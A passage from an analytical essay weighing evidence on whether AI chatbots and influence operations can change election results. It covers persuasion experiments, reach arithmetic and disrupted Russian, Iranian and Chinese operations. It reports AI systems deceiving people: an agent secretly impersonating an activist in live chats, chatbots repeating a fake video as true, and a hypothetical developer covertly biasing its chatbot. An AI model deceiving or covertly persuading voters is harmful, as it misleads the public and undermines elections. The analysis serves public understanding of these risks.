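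However, tailoring may help with some issues and not others. Velez and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and co-authors in which any message moved opinion on basic income, but only microtargeted messages clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

Part of the dispute may be about what counts as personalisation. A chatbot that answers someone's own objection is already tailoring its message, so giving it data about that person may add little. The evidence on whether conversation helps also conflicts. In the *Science* study, conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. The *Science* result deserves more weight because the study was so large.

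If personal data adds less than a point, the Malaysian platform's millions of voter records probably did little to make its messages more convincing. Such records are more useful for deciding whom to contact.

### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it seem to be separate problems. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether models could persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with non-political conversations.

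But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, arguing with facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

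A model might therefore do more for a party by getting its supporters to the polls than by converting its opponents. But signing an online petition is much easier than voting, so the effect on turnout could be far smaller. These results also make it risky to predict votes from the attitude experiments, because a chatbot that changes opinions more than another may be no better at changing what people do.

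### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In most of these experiments, people agree to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks adds political arguments. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

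The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, the shift was one percentage point, with a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

Part of the reason is that two in five users in that group never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But even the people who did get the assistant's arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The model can't argue much in a passing remark. Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

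The researchers chose basic income because many Americans have no firm opinion on it, so they would expect even smaller effects in a heated election. But they kept the instruction restrained and did not train the model to persuade. A company that controlled a popular chatbot could give it a stronger instruction and train it to persuade, at a greater risk of exposure.

This matters for election subversion because the open conversations that work best are often ordinary campaigning. A party is free to put a chatbot on its website to argue its case. An influence operation has to hide who is speaking, but a fake citizen run by a model can still argue openly for a candidate. Waldron cites research in which AI arguments against conspiracy theories worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. So the weak result for hidden persuasion inside an assistant doesn't carry over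 to fake people, provided that voters will talk to them.

### Why the effects don't translate directly into votes

Moldova's 2024 referendum on EU membership would have failed if about 5,300 people had switched from yes to no. If a chatbot could get one in ten yes voters to change their intention, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, and all of them acted on it, an operation would need about 53,000 full conversations on the eve of the vote. If it held the conversations a month earlier and only a third of the effect lasted, it would need about 159,000, or roughly one for every five people who voted yes.

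Even this is optimistic for the operation, because it assumes that nobody argues against its message. In the experiments, people usually hear no rebuttal after talking to the chatbot, and the researchers pay them for their attention. During a campaign, voters also hear from the other side, the news and their families. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides of a debate limited and often eliminated the effects of framing an issue in a particular way.

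If an operation persuades voters early, the effect has time to fade before the election, but if it waits, voters will have already heard most of the arguments. The fading seems to slow down, since about a seventh of the effect in the debater study remained after ten months. A small lasting shift could matter in a very close race, but an operation would have to talk to very many people to produce one.

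Opponents can use the same tools. If two parties hold the same number of conversations with equally good models, most of the changes in votes should cancel out. A party with a better model would still have an advantage. In Chen and colleagues' tests of four newer models in November 2025, the average effect ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A party could also try to discredit its opponent's chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades less when people see it as politically biased.

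Models are most likely to change results in primaries, ballot measures and obscure local races. Ordinary campaigning already persuades voters in primaries and ballot measures. In local races, voters have heard few competing arguments, and a few hundred changed votes can decide the result. Models are less likely to change the result of a presidential election, because most people have made up their minds and both sides can afford the best models.

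### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI-made ads became common during the 2026 US midterm campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by 4 September, backed by just under $80 million in spending, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in its May report. By 11 October, the project had counted 220 ads and $137 million. As of September, Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80 percent of the ads and Democratic ones 11 percent, and 69 percent did not disclose the use of AI.

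Spending on all political ads had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*. The AI ads identified by September therefore accounted for less than 3 percent of that spending. The true share was higher because the project can't recognise every ad that used AI.

Most of this was lawful campaigning, so it is better evidence about persuasion than about subversion. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Texas bill to require disclosure passed the state House but stalled in the state Senate. Some ads went beyond exaggeration. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for U.S. Senate in Texas, appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". A group called Citizens for Sanity posted it and five other AI-made ads mocking him within several days.

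After the election, NPR concluded that AI-generated political ads had not swayed voters. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) cites Republican strategists who said after heavy losses that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race.

That is weak evidence that the ads had no effect. Democrats did well across the country, so Talarico might have won by more without the ads. Strategists on the losing side also have a reason to say the tool will work better next time. If an ad reduced a candidate's vote by half a percentage point, nobody could tell from the result. Detecting that effect would take an experiment that showed the ad to some randomly chosen voters and not to others. Based on the 59 earlier experiments of that kind, the best guess is that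 the effect is small, whether a film crew or a model made the ad.

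## Reach: getting a message in front of voters who trust its source

Even a chatbot that could change one mind in ten has no effect if nobody talks to it. Researchers supplied the audience in the persuasion experiments, but an influence operation has to find its own among people who never asked to hear from it, have plenty of other things to read and may not trust a stranger. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Most research on persuasion by language models measures only whether people accept the message.

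### The cost of starting a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated what both steps would cost. In its first experiment, 5,198 people talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the idea, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, but the increase had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot said it was human or AI made no difference.

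To find an audience outside the survey, the team then spent about $200 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations. In a second round, they offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, fewer than 1% sent the chatbot at least two messages.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
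|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad for the chatbot | $3.68 per conversation | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta ad for the chatbot, with a $1 payment | $2.64 per conversation | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot on Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 per conversation | 5 points | $48 |
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 per view | 0.05 points | $100 |

The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

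The chatbots look cheaper largely because the researchers discounted the video's effect heavily and the chatbot's not at all. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive if it ran as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent, but they used the lowest, 1 percent. With the median figure, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and the chatbot, if discounted equally, would cost between $340 and $530. The chatbot probably deserves a smaller discount, since someone who answers an ad and starts typing is more attentive than someone waiting for a YouTube ad to end. But Chen and colleagues' reading of the transcripts also found that people on Meta were less willing to engage than the survey participants had been.

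These experiments used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are out of date, and newer models have been more persuasive than campaign videos in surveys. A model that persuades twice as many of the people it talks to would halve the cost per person persuaded, but it wouldn't increase the number of people who respond to the ad.

Finding enough people willing to talk is a bigger obstacle than money. Even at $74 each, persuading 25,000 people would cost less than $2 million, compared with the $39 million that Moldovan police say Shor sent to bribe voters. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would persuade 57,000 of them, or one in 2,300. They suspect even this estimate is too high, because people respond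 better to a university's ads than to other advertisers'.

### From five million voters to 300

The same shrinkage happens to any message. Suppose a state has 5 million voters. An operation gets its message in front of 10 percent of them, 2 percent of those pay enough attention to engage with it, and 3 percent of those who engage switch candidates. The number who switch is

5,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 300.

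Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin changes by 600 votes in total. A one-point lead in this state is 50,000 votes, so overturning it would take just over 25,000 switchers.

Because the formula multiplies the three percentages, doubling any of them doubles the result. What matters is how far each one can still rise.

| Reached | Engage | Switch | People who switch | Change in margin |
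|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 300 | 600 |
| 100% | 2% | 3% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 100% | 3% | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 100% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 25,000 | 50,000 |

Engagement matters most because it has the most room to grow, but an operation would have to raise at least two of the three percentages to erase the lead. If the message reached every voter in the state but nothing else changed, the margin would move by only 6,000 votes. If the model instead persuaded everyone who engaged with it to switch, the leading candidate would still be 30,000 votes ahead. An operation that reached only 10 percent of voters would need to engage half of them and convert a tenth of those. If it reached half the electorate, engaging a tenth and converting a tenth of those would be enough. Converting a tenth would match the best results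 from the Canadian and Polish experiments.

The percentages are hypothetical, but an engagement rate of 2 percent isn't obviously low. Chen and colleagues got less than 1 percent, even though they offered people a dollar. Reading a post takes less effort than holding a conversation, so more people might engage with posts, though each would probably be less likely to change their vote.

A smaller electorate doesn't by itself make an election easier to swing, because the operation also has fewer people to reach. With these percentages, the margin moves by 0.012 percentage points whatever the size of the electorate. In North Carolina's 9th district in 2018, which had 283,000 voters, that would have moved the margin by 34 votes, and Harris led by 905. Local races are easier only if an operation can reach a larger share of the voters or the voters know less about the candidates.

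### Who saw Russia's posts in 2016

Counts of how many people an influence operation reached can hide how unevenly they were exposed to it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They estimate that posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran accounts impersonating Americans, could have reached at least 32 million US users in the eight months before the election.

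One percent of the users in the sample accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as over the whole period, the 90 percent of users who saw the least averaged about one Russian post every 11 days.

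Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of those Republicans presumably already planned to vote for Trump, the candidate Russia favoured. Posts that mainly reach a candidate's supporters can still encourage them to vote, but can win over few opponents.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. The study can't rule out a small effect, because one percent of its sample is only about 15 people, users weren't randomly assigned to see the posts, and they may not have read the posts in their feeds. It also leaves out Facebook and the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked that year. It is still the best evidence on what one well-known campaign achieved with real voters, and it suggests that multiplying 32 million people by an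 average persuasion effect would give a badly wrong answer.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers rarely have data like this, so they usually judge an operation by how far its material travelled. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale for this purpose and published it with the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its categories are:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
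2. It spreads to other communities on that platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own accounts.
3. It appears on several platforms and real users pick it up there.
4. It crosses into another medium, such as newspapers or radio.
5. A celebrity or politician amplifies it.
6. It leads to a change in policy or some other concrete response, or it includes a call for violence.

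Model developers applied the scale to most of the operations they disrupted in 2026.

| Operation | What it did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan operator | Batches of 50 posts written to look like spontaneous opinion | One |
| Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" accounts | Comments and cartoons about US tariffs and technology | One |
| LKM, the French agency | About 70 fake news sites and matching X accounts | Two |
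| Bangladeshi operator | Fabricated news for social media videos | Three |
| Russian "Burke Institute" | A supposed think tank promoted on social media | Low Three |
| Iranian fake reporters | Articles in real outlets | Four |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Forgeries and a front research centre | Five |
| Russian state-media desks | Copy for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |

Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two, near the bottom of the scale, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports little authentic engagement for either "Tech and Tariffs" or a second Chinese campaign, which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Some followers of the X accounts for LKM's sites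 were invented personas, and in the first weeks most of these personas were tied to the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the countries LKM wrote about most.

The scale measures how material spreads, so a higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. A single comment by a politician can lift an operation to Category Five even if hardly any voters hear about it. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operator in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried them. That operator targeted rural supporters of the Awami League, the party he was promoting. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the Burke Institute's posts typically drew few views, but that the operators' Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

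The table also has the main weakness of threat reports, since it would omit an operation that reached a large audience without investigators noticing.

### More content, same audience

Graphika, a company that studies online networks, came to similar conclusions about operations from before 2026. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed influence operations that used AI, most of them linked to Russia or China. AI had helped them produce more content faster, but the quality was low and they still reached few real people. CopyCop, a Russian network, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and some of its articles still contained instructions to the model.

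Their evidence is stronger on reach than on quality. Researchers find careless operations most easily, so a collection of detected operations will make AI-written propaganda look cruder than it is. The models have also improved since then. But bad writing alone can't explain the small audiences, because most people never read the articles and so never saw the mistakes. Nimmo similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that operators who can generate content will still struggle without a credible way to get it in front of people.

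### Does the widest reach come through state media?

Anthropic concluded that the operations that distributed their material through state media had the widest authentic reach. The clearest evidence is four accounts that used Claude for editorial work at Russian state outlets. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to write Russian-language articles, some of which appeared on RIA Novosti and spread to other pro-Kremlin publications. He also amplified fabricated claims about President Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. An employee of another state outlet used Claude to write television captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which aired.

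These outlets have a real audience, but Anthropic could measure little of it. It matched Claude's text to published material ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to the copy that aired, but it couldn't tell what share of the outlets' output had involved Claude. It didn't assign the four accounts a category. The outlets already had their audience without Claude, and RT would have broadcast something in that slot anyway. The uplift is therefore whatever Claude's version added to what an ordinary sub-editor would have written, which probably changed very few votes.

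Other cases suggest that state ownership isn't what matters. A network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group in exile, had its own television, satellite and shortwave radio, but Anthropic put it only in Category Two. The pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four with one FM station. The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 both spread through outlets that neither government owned.

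The Russian campaign is the first that OpenAI has rated Category Five. Its operators claimed in reports to their superiors that they had impersonated an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event and a Polish outlet picked it up. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland.

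AI had little to do with this success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write up their work for their bosses, and they also took credit for events they hadn't caused. They didn't need a language model to send a school a fake email. The story spread because newspapers already had readers and Poles already had strong feelings about Bandera. A better statement of Anthropic's finding is that an operation reaches people through an audience built by somebody else, such as a state broadcaster, a newspaper or a politician.

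### Reporters who don't exist

Inventing a reporter is one way to reach such an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of them. The Middle East Monitor, based in the UK, ran at least 21. Others appeared on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can post.

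The same operators used the same model to produce batches of social media comments, which allows an unusually direct comparison between two routes to readers. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

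In this case, a model does seem to have helped with reach. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have found much harder a few years ago. Good English helped them get past editors, which partly made up for not having an audience of their own.

An operation with money could have hired a fluent writer instead, though, and the Russian one recruited real researchers in Latin America who didn't know whom they were working for. The number of readers is also uncertain. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. But followers don't read every article, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The earliest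 article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the operation placed about six or seven a month. Small international-affairs sites are also a poor way to reach undecided voters in a particular state. Placing articles in local newspapers would be more worrying, because they have readers in the right place and often too few staff to check who a contributor is.

### Chatbots that pass on a fake

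Chatbots now have large audiences of their own. During the 2026 campaign, chatbots repeated the contents of a fake video about James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate. Someone who had never seen the video could then get the same content from a source they trusted for other things.

This removes the step at which most messages fail, because a person who asks a chatbot a question has already decided to pay attention. But few people use chatbots this way so far. The Pew Research Center found that 8 percent of US adults used them for information about the 2026 election. In the state with 5 million voters, that would be 400,000 people, slightly fewer than the operation in the earlier example reached.

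Suppose one in 20 of them asks a question that brings up the fake, and the chatbot repeats it as true to a quarter of those. If 3 percent of the resulting 5,000 people switch their votes, the margin moves by 300 votes, half as much as in the earlier example. The maker of the video can't control any of these steps. Chatbots differ in what they repeat, and developers can correct an answer once a journalist or the campaign complains. Releasing a fake the day before the vote gives developers less time to correct answers, but it also reduces the number of voters who will have time to ask about it.

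### A developer who biases its own chatbot

The company that runs a chatbot is in a much stronger position than the maker of a fake video, because it can change the answers for everyone at once. Suppose its chatbot served all 400,000 people in that state who looked for election information this way. If biased answers got 1 percent of them to switch candidates, the margin would move by 8,000 votes. If the answers worked as well as the open conversations about Harris and Trump, which changed the choice of about one person in 25, the margin would move by 32,000. No operation in the table comes close to that, and the company wouldn't have to spend anything to find an audience.

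Both figures are high-end estimates. The 8 percent is spread over several competing chatbots, and the 1 percent is based on an estimate from Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment that was not clearly different from zero. The bias in that experiment also put users off the assistant. A company might avoid this by leaving out facts instead of arguing, but a subtler bias may not persuade as well as an open argument. However, many people who never look for election information ask chatbots about prices, crime or immigration, and a bias in those answers would reach them too.

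The company's main problem is keeping the change secret. Millions of users see the answers, researchers can put the same question to a chatbot thousands of times, and employees may talk. Crude changes become obvious within hours. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. A slight bias would be harder to prove, since people already disagree about what counts as a neutral answer.

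Very few actors could do this, because it takes control of a popular chatbot or enough power over a company that has one. A government may have that power if the company depends on it for contracts or permission to operate. Reach would no longer limit such an actor. The 8 percent is worth tracking because the possible effect grows in proportion to it.

### Could AI agents build an audience of their own?

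The argument so far has relied on operations in which people posted material and hoped someone would read it. Researchers who worry about "swarms" of AI agents describe a slower approach. Thousands of agents could each run one persona for months or years, join local groups, talk about football and potholes, remember what their neighbours care about, and bring up politics only once people trust them. The agents could also share what works. Building an audience takes a long time mainly because people have to do it, and models make that labour cheap.

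The network linked to the People's Mojahedin had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, didn't realise the agent had taken his place. This shows that an agent can keep up a relationship with real people, but not that it can start one, because the contacts already trusted the activist.

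A friend is much more valuable to an operation than someone who scrolls past a post. Suppose every persona makes 50 real friends who vote in the state, no two personas share a friend, every friend pays attention, and 3 percent of the friends switch sides. A thousand personas would change the margin by 3,000 votes, five times as much as in the earlier example. Overturning the 50,000-vote lead would take nearly 17,000 personas with more than 830,000 friends, or one in six of the state's voters. In a town of 50,000 voters with a one-point lead, about 170 personas would be enough, but they would still have to befriend one voter in six. Many of those voters would know one another and might wonder why nobody had met the personas in person.

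The accounts also have to survive. If each has a 90 percent chance of surviving each month, 28 percent will last a year. At 70 percent, only about 1 percent will. The agents can open new accounts in seconds, but new accounts start with no friends on the platform. Accounts in a swarm also don't fail independently, because they tend to share software, instructions and habits. Anthropic could link LKM's sites partly because the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another, and a single investigation exposed the whole network. Better agents would vary their behaviour more, but agents that never share anything give up much of the advantage of working as a swarm.

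The results so far are not encouraging for operators. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned had written a plan for lasting, believable accounts with everyday content, but OpenAI still found little authentic engagement with the group's campaign. Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube that used AI voiceovers, had accumulated 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that it failed to gain organic engagement. View and subscriber counts are easy to fake, as the Malaysian platform's dashboard showed.

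None of these operations had agents as capable as today's, so their failures are only moderate evidence about the future. The 2016 data also give a reason to take swarms seriously. Just 1 percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the Russian posts in users' feeds, and most of those posts arrived because ordinary people had shared them. Building an audience looks like a lottery that few accounts win, and a model can run far more accounts. If one account in a hundred succeeds, running 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000 would produce 100 winners instead of ten. But the supply of attention doesn't grow with the number of accounts. Rival swarms, ordinary campaigns and everyone else who wants to be heard compete for it, so the success rate would probably fall as more people tried.

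Swarms are most likely to work first in small, weakly moderated online communities where an election is several years away, because the operators can start early and nobody has a professional reason to watch. Convincing evidence that they work would be an operation that started with no followers and kept getting replies from real voters who hadn't already agreed with it.

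## Disruption and doubt: attempts that need few votes or none

An operation that can't win over enough voters may still keep some of them at home, or get a court or election board to throw out the result. Suppose a candidate leads by 1,000 votes. The rival wins if 501 of the leader's supporters switch sides, or if 1,001 stay home. Switching takes fewer people because each one also adds a vote to the rival's total. Getting a court to annul the election doesn't require changing anyone's vote.

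These attempts can also succeed with shorter-lived effects. Most of a chatbot's effect on attitudes may fade within a month, but a false belief about when or how to vote only has to last until the polls close.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), this was the first known large-scale use of a cloned voice to deter American voters.

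Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the fake Biden robocalls. He had earlier worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission later fined Kramer. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script and paid an acquaintance $150 for the recording, and a calling company then placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. The acquaintance, a street magician, said that the audio cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, according to PolitiFact. The League of Women Voters, which sued Kramer, says the operation took 36 hours from start to finish.

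AI supplied only a convincing voice at short notice, and voice-cloning software isn't a language model. Kramer already had decades of campaign experience, a list of voters and a company to place the calls. An impressionist could probably have recorded the same message, although finding a good one would have taken longer than 20 minutes.

Biden wasn't on the ballot but won as a write-in candidate, by far more than 9,581 votes, so he would have won even if everyone Kramer called had stayed home. The same calls might matter in a closer race. To erase a lead of 905 votes, like the one in North Carolina's 9th district in 2018, they would have to keep more than 9 percent of the people called from voting, and everyone kept from voting would have to be a supporter of the leader. That seems unlikely, since experiments have generally found that recorded calls urging people to vote have little effect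 on turnout. A lie about the rules might work better than a reminder, but researchers can't ethically test one in a real election.

A jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the defence called the primary a meaningless straw poll, because the national party hadn't approved it, and argued that the message never named Biden. Kramer testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI. The FCC fined him $6 million for displaying a false caller ID, and he says he won't pay. In the League's civil suit, in which Kramer never appeared, a federal court ruled that he had violated the Voting Rights Act and barred him from making such calls nationwide.

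The companies involved were easier to hold to account. Mass robocalls can't reach anyone without a telephone company, and a telephone company has a business to lose. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, and two other companies accepted a court-approved settlement with the League in May 2025 (League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025)).

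### Fake evidence of fraud

Unlike false voting instructions, fake evidence of fraud can still be useful after the polls close, because it can help a losing side that is looking for reasons to reject the count.

Between February and August 2026, Brennan Center researchers tested whether chatbots would support such claims. They posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that none endorsed a claim, even when the researchers pressed them. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors, was surprised, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), he suggested that the chatbots' polite tone might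 make their corrections easier to accept.

The details were less reliable, and half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

The image tests went much worse. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including images of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and of a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. Since August 2026, California has required companies to put digital labels in AI-generated images, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't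 look for the labels.

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the image tests on six generators in October and found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now responded with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Image tools had already produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases in a 2024 test for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*.

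These tests measure what the tools will produce. A forger could already make a fake federal memo with a word processor, so the tools help less than the results suggest. They help most with realistic pictures of events that never happened, which used to require a skilled editor or a staged scene.

The chatbots' good record on conspiracy theories may also depend on the theories being old. Courts and journalists have debunked claims about rigged machines many times, but nobody has had time to debunk a new accusation against a candidate. The fake video about James Talarico appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims. Norden takes some comfort from how little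 claims of election fraud change between elections, but that doesn't help a candidate facing a new accusation.

### Flooding an election office

Opponents of an election office can also use up its staff's time. Many American states let private citizens challenge other people's voter registrations, and anyone can ask for public records. Officials have to deal with each filing, often in the busy weeks before an election.

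Both tactics worked on a large scale before chatbots were common. ProPublica reported in 2023 that activists had challenged nearly 100,000 registrations in Georgia since a 2021 law confirmed that one person could file any number of challenges. Six people had filed about 89,000 of the challenges, and they needed little more than software that compares the voter roll with other lists. In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Trump supporters sent election offices in nearly two dozen states requests for voting records, many with the same copied wording.

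A model could still make this worse because it can write 200 different records requests in minutes, a job that used to be tedious. If 200 people send an office the same request, its clerks can write one answer and send it to everyone. But if the requests are all different and each takes an hour to answer, clerks with a total of 20 spare hours a week would need ten weeks to answer them.

Neither the Georgia challenges nor the 2022 requests can show whether AI has since increased the number of challenges or requests. Measuring that would require counts from the same offices over several years, and even then a more heated political climate could explain a rise.

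Overloading an election office doesn't by itself favour either candidate, but it can make the office slower and more prone to mistakes, which look suspicious to people who already expect fraud. Mass voter challenges can do more direct damage because they can target areas that vote for one party, but an official still has to accept them. In Georgia, only about one challenge in nine led officials to remove a voter or mark a registration as challenged. The same filings could do far more harm if the board were more willing to accept them.

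### Threats and impersonation

Threats can drive experienced staff out of an office. In December 2020, Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani falsely described real security footage from Atlanta, accusing two election workers, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, of counting fraudulent ballots. Investigators cleared them, but by then strangers had sent them so many threats that Freeman left her home. In 2023 a jury ordered Giuliani to pay them about $148 million.

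In the Brennan Center's 2024 survey, 38 percent of local election officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. The center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that officials were still concerned about safety and also worried about AI and online misinformation. But a survey of officials' concerns can't show that AI has increased the threats.

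A model is probably little help in making most threats, because a frightening message can be one sentence long. On Election Day in 2024, hoax bomb threats briefly interrupted voting in several states, and the FBI said many came from Russian email domains. In response, election officials kept some polling places open later.

AI may help more with impersonation. Someone using a cloned voice could tell a polling place to close early and would have to fool only one person, whereas a robocall works only if thousands believe it. Staff can protect against this by calling back on a number they already have before acting on an unusual order, which works however good the imitation is.

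Over several years, threats may do more harm by driving officials to resign than by disrupting any single election. An honest official who leaves out of fear may be replaced by someone more willing to discard votes.

### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, suspected interference was enough to void a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist whom few Romanians had heard of weeks earlier, finished first in the first round on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount four days later and confirmed the result on 2 December, according to the Venice Commission (2025), a European advisory body on constitutional law. McGrath (2024) reports in *Top court annuls Romania's first round of presidential voting* that on 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had run a coordinated online campaign for Georgescu. On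 6 December, less than two days before the run-off, the court annulled the whole election.

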